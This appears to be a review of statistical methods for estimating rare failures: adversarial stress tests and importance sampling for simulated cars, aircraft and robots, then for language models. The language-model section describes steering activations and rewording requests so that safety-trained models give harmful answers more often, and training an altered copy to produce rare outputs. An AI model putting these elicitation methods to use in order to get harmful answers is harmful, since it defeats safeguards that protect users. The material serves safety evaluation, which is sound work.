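Searches can still expose differences that ordinary tests miss. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) tested two neural networks that each controlled a car following another on a simulated motorway. One was trained to imitate examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning. Both had passed ten simulated hours of ordinary tests without a collision, and the imitator had kept a larger minimum distance from the car ahead. An adversary then drove the leading car and tried to make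 the following car hit it. In 50,000 episodes against each network, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitator and 16 with the network trained by reinforcement learning.

These counts do not show that the imitator would crash 700 times as often in normal traffic, because the adversary's reward ignored how likely its driving was, although its speed and acceleration had realistic limits. Each training run tended to settle on one way of causing a crash, so a developer would need several runs to find more. Kuutti and colleagues criticise earlier adaptive stress testing of self-driving cars because pedestrians controlled by the adversary were at fault in most of the collisions. Training a car on such cases might do little to reduce the crashes it could avoid.

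### Turning the search into an estimator

Corso and colleagues also trained an adversary, but theirs learns to produce each failure in proportion to how often it occurs naturally, rather than to find the most likely failure. They then used the adversary as the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

If the disturbances determine everything that happens in the simulator, the ideal adversary chooses each one with probability

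natural probability × (chance of failure after this disturbance / chance of failure now)

There is no square root because the adversary controls every chance event. It picks a disturbance that triples the chance of failure three times as often as that disturbance would naturally occur. The chances of failure are unknown, so one version of the method trains a network to estimate them. The other adjusts the adversary directly towards the disturbances that led to failures, using their importance weights. Both begin with milder events and raise the threshold step by step, as in the cross-entropy method.

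Corso and colleagues tested the method on a simple rule-based controller that balances a pendulum while random pushes disturb it for 20 steps. The pushes took a few fixed values in one version and varied continuously in the other. The true failure rates, which they measured with five million natural episodes, were 2.53 and 1.96 in 100,000. They gave each method 50,000 episodes and repeated every test ten times. The table shows each method's average error as a share of the true rate, taking its best result with one, two or four proposals.

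| Method | Fixed pushes | Continuous pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, ignoring the pendulum's state | 51% | 25% |
| Adversary with estimated failure chances | 35% | 30% |
| Adversary adjusted directly | 11% | 10% |

Plain sampling did badly because 50,000 episodes contain only about one failure. The best adversaries reduced the error roughly tenfold, to about the limit of what the experiment could detect. Five million natural episodes contain only about 100 to 130 failures, so the reference rates have a relative error of 9% to 10%.

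The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. With continuous pushes, a single directly adjusted adversary usually learned to cause only one kind of fall, and its estimates averaged 51% below the true rate. The estimates varied by only about 2 percentage points between the ten repetitions, so a tester would have had little reason to doubt them. Adding a second adversary that specialised in the other direction reduced the average error to 10%. If a tester's adversaries found both kinds of fall before retraining but only one afterwards, the failure rate would seem to have halved even if it had stayed the same.

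Mixing in episodes from the natural distribution did not improve the estimates, possibly, Corso and colleagues suggest, because those episodes never contained a failure. They also report that early experiments with many disturbances per step did not work.

### Later methods

Later work has mostly tried to cover more types of failure and to handle longer episodes. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the estimates of Corso and colleagues vary too much for long episodes or large sets of disturbances, and that methods like that of Uesato and colleagues can usually steer only a few inputs. Their method keeps a collection of simulated episodes, tends to replace an episode when a new one better represents the natural mix of failures, and then refits the proposal to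 the collection. It gives partial credit to near misses so that it can get started when almost every episode is safe. They report more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling on four simulated systems, including a pendulum where the method found both kinds of fall.

*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists tree search and two newer search algorithms for adaptive stress testing, deep reinforcement learning and Go-Explore. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a statistical model of the system that takes little compute to run to decide where to test next, then reweights the results to estimate the failure rate. Two methods from 2026, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Reichherzer and colleagues, extend the idea of learning from a weaker version of a system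 to language models. Both sample from altered models that fail more often. Reichherzer and colleagues warn that reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces, a weakness the humanoid's predictor shares.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to combine failure prediction with training. A predictor learns from the current agent's episodes and picks risky situations for training a specialist. A switch then uses the predictor's score to choose between the specialist and the original agent. On a simulated four-legged robot, the failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. Training on randomly chosen situations reduced it only to 3.57 at best, but the two procedures also used different settings and amounts of data.

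Almost half of the robot's improvement came from adjusting the threshold at which the specialist takes over, rather than from further training. The adjustment lowered the failure rate from 2.43 in 10,000 after six rounds to 1.47. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the specialist alone failed in 2.13% of episodes, the original agent in 1.87%, and the two together in 1.40%. In another set of 1,000 episodes, the combined system fixed 19 of the original agent's failures and introduced 8 new ones. Focusing the training on risky situations can therefore make an agent worse in ordinary ones, and a test limited to the old failures would not reveal this.

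In a test with a physical robot arm that picks up a banana, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. This estimate comes from 50 weighted trials that contain about as much information as 12 unweighted ones. At a failure rate of 3.72%, 12 trials would produce less than half a failure on average, so the result gives little information about the size of the improvement.

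## Testing vehicles and aircraft in simulated traffic

The researchers chose the natural distribution for the humanoid, the racing car and the pendulum, so they knew it exactly. Because cars and aircraft share roads and airspace with people, a tester has to estimate how those people behave, usually from recordings, before simulating normal use. Every failure rate the simulator produces depends on that estimate.

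### The risk ratio in aviation

Engineers judge aircraft collision avoidance systems such as ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, by the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The risk ratio is a rate ratio in which flying without the system corresponds to the model before training.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations of TCAS, which large aircraft must carry. In these simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.016) if both have it and both pilots follow its instructions.

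The simulated aircraft come from an *encounter model*, a probabilistic model of how aircraft move when they are close to each other. Engineers search radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close, extract variables such as altitude and speed, and fit a joint distribution to them. The distribution has to preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. To create an encounter, the engineers draw starting positions and speeds from one part of the model, then repeatedly draw each aircraft's next movement from another. The models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States.

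Near-collisions are so rare in these encounters that engineers estimate their probability with importance sampling, sometimes using the cross-entropy method. The rate of near-collisions per flight hour is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the probability that an encounter ends in a near-collision. The number of encounters per hour is nearly the same with and without the system, so it cancels in the ratio of the two rates, and engineers don't need to know it.

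A near-collision is only a proxy for a collision. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten near-collisions are actual collisions. The risk ratio is the same for near-collisions and collisions only if this share is the same with and without the system.

A collision avoidance system can also cause near-collisions, by steering an aircraft toward another that it would have missed. Suppose 1,000 of a million encounters would end in a near-collision without the system. With it, 100 of them still do, and so do 50 encounters that would have been harmless, so the risk ratio is 150/1,000, or 0.15. Retraining then lowers the first group to 50 but raises the second to 120, and the risk ratio rises to 0.17. A tester who used only the 1,000 dangerous encounters would see the ratio fall from 0.10 to 0.05. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) compared aircraft-detecting neural networks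 trained with and without extra emphasis on errors that raise collision risk, but tested them only on encounters that would have ended in a near-collision if the aircraft had taken no avoiding action.

The choice of encounters affects how two systems compare, even when both face the same ones. Lee and colleagues reproduce official 2018 figures for TCAS and a version of ACAS X on three sets of encounters. The table gives near-collisions per 10,000 encounters.

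| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | ACAS X rate / TCAS rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| SAVAL | 75 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 0.83 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 0.46 |

The LLCEM set comes from the radar-based model, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). The near-collision rate for TCAS varies almost 190-fold across the three sets, while the ratio between the TCAS and ACAS X rates varies less than twofold. This is good evidence that ratios depend less than absolute rates on the choice of encounters. ACAS X had a lower rate than TCAS on all three sets, but only one set supports a claim that it halved the rate. If all encounters have equal weight, each system had more than 1,000 near-collisions on each set, so chance explains little of the disagreement between sets.

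Researchers sometimes apply a risk ratio from one kind of traffic to another. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of urban air taxis, accounts for ACAS X with a risk ratio of 0.005 instead of simulating it. This assumes that ACAS X reduces risk 200-fold, which is true only if the system works as well among air taxis as it did in the encounters used to estimate the ratio.

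Flight tests check the simulation, but they cannot measure rates this low. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters, and the aircraft stayed safely apart in all of them. The developers used the data to update and validate their simulation. By the rule of three, even 279 realistic encounters without a near-collision would only give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. Line pilots then flew with the system for nine months in normal operations, and this showed that the alerting and tracking software still needed changes.

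Accident records can't show whether ACAS X reduces collisions either. Jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, which works out to about one collision every nine years. If ACAS X cut collisions by 20%, in line with the LLCEM result, airlines would have to fly for about 2,400 years with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

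### Tilting ordinary traffic towards danger

Developers of self-driving cars also fit traffic models to recordings. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Ji and colleagues that learns a distribution of scenarios from real data on cars following one another. The method runs the driving system on these scenarios in simulation and gives each scenario a risk score.

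A tester can turn such a model into a proposal for importance sampling by *tilting* it towards danger. If f(x) is the probability of an episode in ordinary traffic and d(x) is a score of how dangerous it is, the tilted distribution is

g(x) = f(x) e^(λd(x)) / C

where λ sets the strength of the tilt and C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the drone example, tilting the normal distribution of gusts with λ = 4.95 and the gust itself as the score gives a normal distribution with a mean of 4.95, the final proposal of the cross-entropy method.

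*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tests a complete driving system, including its neural networks for perception and control. It uses adaptive importance sampling to estimate the probability of an accident under a model of standard traffic behaviour. In a motorway scenario, this method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%, plain sampling needs ten million drives. A twofold gain reduces that to five million, and a 20-fold gain reduces it to 500,000.

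Because the tilt gives each failure the weight C e^(−λd(x)), the tester has to know C, the average of e^(λd(x)) over ordinary traffic. Rare, dangerous episodes dominate this average, and plain sampling seldom produces them. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues increase λ in small steps so that neighbouring distributions overlap. This makes the ratio between their constants easier to estimate, and the product of the ratios gives C. At each step, a neural network reshapes the samples to resemble those of the next. Sinha and colleagues present the method as a tool for comparing models as well as for estimating a single rate.

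In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the cars around the vehicle being tested to choose dangerous manoeuvres. Almost every moment of ordinary driving contains no information about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks among simulated cars, and report that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimate.

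These speed-ups measure how quickly the tester can estimate the failure rate under the traffic model, but not how close that rate is to the one on the road. He and colleagues, who include Feng and Liu from the 2023 study, warn that the two rates may differ.

### Diffusion models, a commercial truck and industry practice

Much of the work since then searches for varied failures, often with *diffusion models*, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained such models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at a crossroads. During training, they repeatedly kept the 10% of samples that came closest to a collision, as in the cross-entropy method.

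Plain sampling, run as a check on the results, took three weeks on a computer cluster. The failure rate depended heavily on the direction the other car came from.

| Other car comes from | Plain simulations | Collisions | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 1.45 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 |

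In the south scenario, about 21% of the diffusion model's samples led to a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. The generated failures covered about 80% of the range of real ones in that scenario but only 43% in the west scenario. An importance sampler that used the west model as its proposal could easily miss some kinds of failure. The researchers could see this only because they already had 1,083 natural failures for comparison. The paper compares the variety of failures but does not use the generated samples to estimate the failure rate.

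In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system. Before that, most of these methods had been tried only on simple driving programs. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In plain sampling, the commercial system had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, while a simple textbook driving model crashed in 40.1% of its episodes. This result puts the commercial system's failure rate in this scenario below about 1.5 in 1,000.

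Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes, and a diffusion model did so in 3.1%, or nine episodes. Despite the paper's title, Warner and colleagues do not calculate a weighted failure rate from these results. In four of the nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than is physically possible, so a better planner might not have avoided them once the danger arose. The failures from stress testing mostly followed one pattern, while those from the diffusion model were more varied and more probable under the assumed sensor errors.

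Some car makers already use methods that estimate rates. Song and colleagues, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, presented recent research to 21 practitioners at a car company. The practitioners said their testing already used techniques similar to splitting but was limited by the large number of variables in a traffic scenario. Of the 17 studies in the review, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about whether testing had covered enough.

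The practitioners also saw a use for a method that searches for scenarios where two versions of a driving system behave differently, similar to the stress test that compared ACAS X with TCAS.

### Training on the failures found

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the failures back into training. A diffusion model trained on real traffic controls the surrounding vehicles. An adversary steers a few of them towards a collision and is penalised for moving them too far from ordinary behaviour. The tested car then trains on the resulting episodes, and the cycle repeats with a stronger adversary.

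The researchers measured the improvement on recorded scenes they had not used for tuning, at two strengths of the adversary. Collisions fell by 30% to 37.5%. On the tuning scenes, collisions had fallen by 100% with the weaker adversary and about 43% with the stronger one, so the gain against the weaker adversary was much smaller on new scenes. Testing on new scenes gives better evidence than replaying old failures, but the same kind of adversary produced both the training failures and the test.

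Guo and colleagues do not report how often the retrained car crashed in ordinary simulated traffic, although they could have measured this. In a separate test with the adversary switched off, cars crashed in 3.57% of runs. At that rate, about 1,100 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the crash rate. That rate suggests that even without the adversary, the simulation is much harsher than real traffic, or that the driving program is much weaker than a commercial one.

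Retraining may also have made the car's driving rougher. The paper reports a change in mean acceleration of up to −130.91% on the test scenes and interprets it as more cautious driving. But if the measure is the size of the acceleration, it cannot fall by more than 100%. The chart shows percentage gains, so the negative figure may mean that the car accelerated and braked more than twice as hard, which could cause new collisions in traffic where nobody is trying to hit the car.

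Improvement on hard cases does not guarantee improvement on easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight openly available driving programs and found that most could pass a difficult test and fail a milder version of it. They also object that many searches create situations no vehicle could survive, and training on these may teach a car to be overcautious.

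### From the simulator to the road

The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review ranked the credibility of simulation third among twelve open questions in testing, with an average score of 4.20 out of 5. The problem is that even a perfectly unbiased estimator recovers only the simulated failure rate. Let f̂(x) be the probability of an episode in the traffic model and f(x) its probability on the road. If the agent behaves the same in both, and every simulated failure could also occur in reality, then

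simulated rate / real rate = the average of f̂(x)/f(x) over the failures that happen on the road

This formula does not include the traffic model's accuracy on any other episodes. A model can match every common statistic of ordinary driving and still give a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of 100.

This can easily happen in the drone example. Suppose one gust in 1,000 comes from a storm, and storm gusts have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. A developer who records 1,000 gusts will typically see one or no storm gusts, and will reasonably fit the usual normal distribution. The drone crashes in gusts above 4.75, and retraining raises this limit to 5.5.

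| | Crashes per million flights, fitted model | Crashes per million flights, real gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.0 | 58 |
| After retraining | 0.019 | 33 |
| Improvement | 54-fold | 1.7-fold |

Importance sampling would estimate each rate in the first column to within a few per cent, but it would not correct for the missing storms.

Modeling the timing of sensor errors incorrectly can cause the same kind of mistake. Warner and colleagues did not fit the sensor errors in their truck test to data. They treat them as an upper bound, arguing that a sensor that meets the specification will make smaller errors and therefore be at least as safe. But their model draws a new error at every time step, so the probability that ten errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in a given direction is about one in 100 million. If a real sensor's error persisted for those ten steps, the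 probability would be 16%, even with errors no larger at any single step. A sensor that meets the specification could therefore still cause more crashes than the test predicts.

A simulator can't estimate how often a failure happens if it never produces that failure, however many encounters it runs. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots always obey the collision avoidance system, TCAS, after a fixed delay. Real pilots sometimes don't. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory, and their aircraft collided with another.

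### Ratios and near misses as remedies

The ratio of two agents' failure rates can be more trustworthy than either rate, because the traffic model's errors can cancel. The formula above shows that they cancel if the model is wrong by the same average factor for the old agent's failures as for the new agent's. The ACAS X and TCAS results suggest that this can hold roughly for two systems with the same job. It fails badly in the drone example, because the crashes that remain after retraining are further into the part of the distribution where the model is least accurate. Training often has this effect, since it removes the common failures first.

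A developer can make the claim less dependent on the traffic mix by reporting a separate ratio for each type of situation. The overall ratio is the average of these, weighted by each type's share of the old agent's failures. Suppose retraining the car at the crossroads cut collisions with cars from the north tenfold and changed nothing else. If other cars came equally often from all four directions, the total rate would fall 4.6-fold. If cars came from the north only a tenth as often as from each of the other directions, it would fall 1.6-fold. The size of the improvement depends on the mix, but no mix of these types would raise the total rate, because no type got worse. This covers only the types of situation that the simulator includes, and each type needs enough failures for its own comparison.

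Another reply is to calibrate the simulator against real near misses, which are much more common than crashes. In the drone example, the fitted model predicts about 3 gusts above 4 in every 100,000, while real weather produces about 12. A developer who recorded 100,000 gusts would probably notice the discrepancy, long before observing enough crashes to measure their rate. Milder events are less useful because the model underestimates the frequency of gusts above 3 by only about 11%, which would take several hundred thousand recordings to detect.

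Aviation already collects data of this kind. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS and ACAS X automatically broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, and that researchers and regulators combine these reports with surveillance data on nearby aircraft. This monitoring showed that TCAS alerts were poorly suited to some airspace, which helped the developers of ACAS X reduce unwanted alerts. This is evidence that data from real encounters can correct a design's assumptions about traffic, though in this case the problem was frequent alerts rather than rare collisions.

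## Experiments on language models

A tester who simulates traffic has to estimate how other road users behave. Similarly, a tester of a language model has to estimate how likely people are to make each request, since nobody can calculate this. But the model writes its answer by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and it computes the probability of each token before drawing it. A tester who can read these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any answer to a given request.

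### Unusual requests and unlucky answers

Let f(x) be the probability of request x in normal use, and h(x) the probability that the model's answer to x contains the failure. The failure rate is

p = Σ f(x) h(x)

A failure can be rare because few requests cause it, or because an ordinary request only occasionally gets a bad answer. Suppose two models each fail on average once in 100,000 attempts. Model A always fails on one request in 100,000 and never on any other. Model B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. A tester who puts 300,000 different requests to each model has a 95% chance of seeing a failure in either. A tester who writes 300 requests and repeats each one 1,000 times still has a 95% chance of seeing a failure in model B, but only a 0.3% chance of seeing one in model A.

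Safety tests usually draw only one or a few answers per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) examined what such tests can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five openly available, safety-trained models. For each request, they recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 10,000 random answers. A model trained as a judge scored the answers for harm.

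| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests that failed at least once. It does not give failure rates, and it is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. The Olmo result suggests that the judge makes fewer false alarms than that. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers is at most about one in 50,000. The rate could be higher on another model's answers.

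Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request. The same could happen with two versions of one model, so a developer who samples one answer per request on a small benchmark may get the direction of the change wrong.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

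Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate h(x) for a single request without drawing tens of thousands of answers. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its internal activations shifted during generation so that harmful answers become more common.

As in any long episode, an answer's importance weight is a product of ratios, here one per token, and can become very large. Two features of the design limit it. At each token, the proposal mixes the altered model's probabilities with the original's. With an even mix, no single ratio can exceed 2. After a set number of tokens, the original model takes over, and every later ratio is exactly 1. An answer that the mixture steers for 20 tokens therefore has a weight of at most 2²⁰, or about a million. This limit is loose, but it doesn't grow with the length of the answer. A version of the cross-entropy method, run on a tenth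 of the requests, sets the strength of the shift, the mix and the switching point, and the same settings are then used for all the requests.

With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with references from 10,000 plain answers. Angell and colleagues report matching the references with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), each tested on 20 leading questions. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

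The references can't be used to confirm rates much below one in 10,000. That is the lowest nonzero rate 10,000 answers can show, and it corresponds to a single failure, which is compatible with any true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference was zero. About a tenth of requests with a true rate of one in 100,000 would produce a failure by luck and enter the comparison with a reference at least ten times too high, so an accurate estimate for them would look wrong.

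Some reported rates are far lower than this. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is 5 in a trillion. Confirming that the rate is no higher than that would take about 600 billion answers without a failure.

The estimated rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of 300 million. For Qwen2.5-7B, a rewording raised the estimate for one request from exactly zero to 14%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such contrasts, and the low figures may be too low because the proposal missed some harmful answers. But plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers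 sooner.

Safety training may lower the failure rate for a benchmark's published wording of a request from one in 1,000 to one in a billion while hardly changing the rate for other wordings. To measure the overall effect, a developer would have to test many wordings and average their failure rates in proportion to how often people use each one. That average can depend on very few wordings. Suppose one wording in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and all the others fail once in a billion attempts. The average rate is one in 10,000, but a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 74% chance of missing every wording that fails often. If it misses them, the measured average would be one in a billion, even with perfect estimates for each wording tested.

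### Training the proposal on its own samples

The altered models in that study have only a few settings to adjust, and the method needs examples of the failure to get started. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, by changing a set of added weights that affect every step of the writing. They call the method *Iterative Unalignment*, and tested it on harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular token in a story. It works as follows:

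1. Draw 128 answers from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Score each answer by how strongly the copy leaned towards the event. If the event is the appearance of a certain token, the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the copy gave this token at each position. This is informative even if the token never appeared.
3. Subtract a penalty for how far the copy's probabilities have moved from the original's, added up over all positions.
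4. Adjust the copy's weights slightly to raise the average result.
5. Compute the effective sample size from the importance weights. If it is too small, strengthen the penalty, and if it is larger than necessary, weaken it.
6. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh answers from the copy and compute the weighted estimate.

The method works only if the penalty has a suitable strength. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns a few easy ways of producing the event and neglects the rest, so the estimate comes out too low. If it is too strong, the event stays rare. The relative error depends on χ², the unevenness of the weights among failures, but Yang and colleagues found that penalising χ² directly left the weights much more spread out. The answers that contribute most to χ² are the ones the copy almost never writes, so a batch of 128 usually contains none of them. Their penalty is a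 Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the copy's own answers. It depends mainly on answers that the copy does write, so it can be estimated from a batch.

Checking the estimates required events whose true probabilities could be measured another way, such as the appearance of a particular token. At each position in an ordinary answer, the original model gives every possible token a probability. Adding up a token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the fraction of answers that contain it, even if none of the sampled answers do. With about a million ordinary answers, this method measured a rate of 4 in a billion to within 1%. No similar method exists for most real failures, such as insecure code, because they don't depend on a single token.

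The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million weights and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Most events were single tokens, with rates as low as one in a billion. In one case, GPT-2 would write a particular token once in about 70 million answers of ten tokens each. That token appeared in 26% of the trained copy's answers, and the final estimate was 11% below the reference.

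For GPT-2 events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that plain sampling needs, including the training of the copy. The advantage depends strongly on how rare the event is, because training takes the same amount of computing for every event. For ten-token answers, training takes as much computing as sampling about 46,000 plain answers. The table shows results for three words that must appear in a given order. The last column is the computing plain sampling needs divided by the computing the method needs, so plain sampling needed less computing where the figure is below 1.

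| True rate | Plain answers needed | Answers needed from the trained copy | Computing saved, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

A method meets the accuracy standard in this table if 95% of its estimates are within a factor of ten of the true failure rate, p. This is too loose for most comparisons between two versions of a model. Plain sampling meets the standard after about 3/p answers.

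Once the copy was trained, 128 of its answers gave an estimate whose error was below 1.2 orders of magnitude (about 16-fold) in 95% of repetitions, averaged over 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million. Suppose a developer makes one such estimate before safety training and one after, and the training changed nothing. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the developer would still see an apparent improvement of at least tenfold about one time in eight. An apparent improvement would have to exceed about 27-fold to arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The real errors may be less symmetrical, because a copy that misses some ways of failing gives estimates that are too low.

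Drawing more answers helps, and it takes little extra time once the copy exists. For ten-token answers, drawing ten times as many would add about six seconds to more than three minutes of training. But the strictest accuracy standard for which Yang and colleagues report results is a factor of about three. With two estimates that accurate, a measured improvement would need to exceed about fourfold to be distinguished from estimation error, so they have not shown that the method can detect a halving of the failure rate.

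Real failures would probably be harder to measure as well. For single tokens, the score in step 2 rewards exactly the event being measured. Yang and colleagues also used a copy trained to produce one word to estimate related events, such as that word appearing together with others, or either that word or any of several alternatives appearing. The error grew as these events differed more from the one the copy was trained to produce. When three words could appear in any order, the largest reduction in computation fell to 11-fold. All the GPT-2 tests used one fixed opening, and the Gemma-2 tests used one fixed request, so they cover only the h(x) part of the failure rate.

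*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read or text that is itself very improbable. The sampler cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a tilted distribution like the ones used for dangerous traffic. The method then combines samples from several strengths of tilt.

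Yang and colleagues ran this sampler on five of their token events, using 1.38 times as much compute as their own method. Its estimates were good for an event with a rate of 6 in 10,000. At 1 in 87,000, both it and Iterative Unalignment were about a third too low. On the three rarer events, the sampler never found the token and returned zero, though such runs can still pass the standard convergence check. Yang and colleagues did not tune the sampler for each event, so this may be a weaker test than its designers would have run.

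### Estimating over random requests

The methods so far hold the request fixed. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton instead varied the request and had the model always pick the most probable token, which removes chance from the answer. They asked how often a random request makes the model pick one particular token. Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using transformers with one, two and four layers and tokens whose true rates lie between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

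Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of estimator. One uses importance sampling to search for requests that trigger the target token, and reweights them by how likely they are. For the rarest tokens it often finds no such request, so its estimate is zero. The other uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes from a request before choosing a token. It records the activations for n random requests and splits each set into the part that pushes towards the target token and the remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder. From 10,000 requests, it gets 100 million artificial combinations, and it can count how many would trigger the token.

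The trick is valid only if the two parts are independent, and in language models they often are not. Parulekar and Liu found that the resulting errors are mostly overestimates. They propose applying splitting to the activations instead, with increasingly high thresholds leading towards the target token. This avoids the independence assumption but requires fitting a distribution to the activations. A sample of ordinary requests contains little information about the tail of that distribution, where rare tokens arise, and Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that any mismatch there biases the estimate.

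Which estimator looks best depends on how the errors are scored. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q̂ of a true rate q with the Itakura–Saito loss,

q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1

Under Wu and Hilton's loss, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so they adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a method that requires knowing the true rates. Parulekar and Liu use a different loss, which stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate should count. When underestimates and overestimates count about equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method does better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the recombination method can do better because it tends to overestimate.

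Penalising underestimates makes sense for a developer who has to show that a failure rate is below a ceiling, but not for one who claims that training reduced the rate, because errors in either direction can make that claim misleading. Like the errors of a traffic model, the overestimates cancel in the rate ratio only if they inflate both models' rates by the same factor. Their size depends on the model's activations, which training changes.

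### Forecasting the worst request

A test with 1,000 requests will probably miss the kind of request that turns up once in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the model will behave on such requests. They estimate h(x) for each request in a small test, look at how the highest values grow as the test gets larger, and extend the trend.

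Let Q(n) be the value of h that only one request in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = A + B ln n

This form comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under it, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q by the same constant. If one request in 100 fails on at least one attempt in a million, and one in 1,000 fails on at least one attempt in 10,000, the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the constant is two-thirds. The formula then predicts that one request in 10,000 fails at least about 0.2% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7% of the time.

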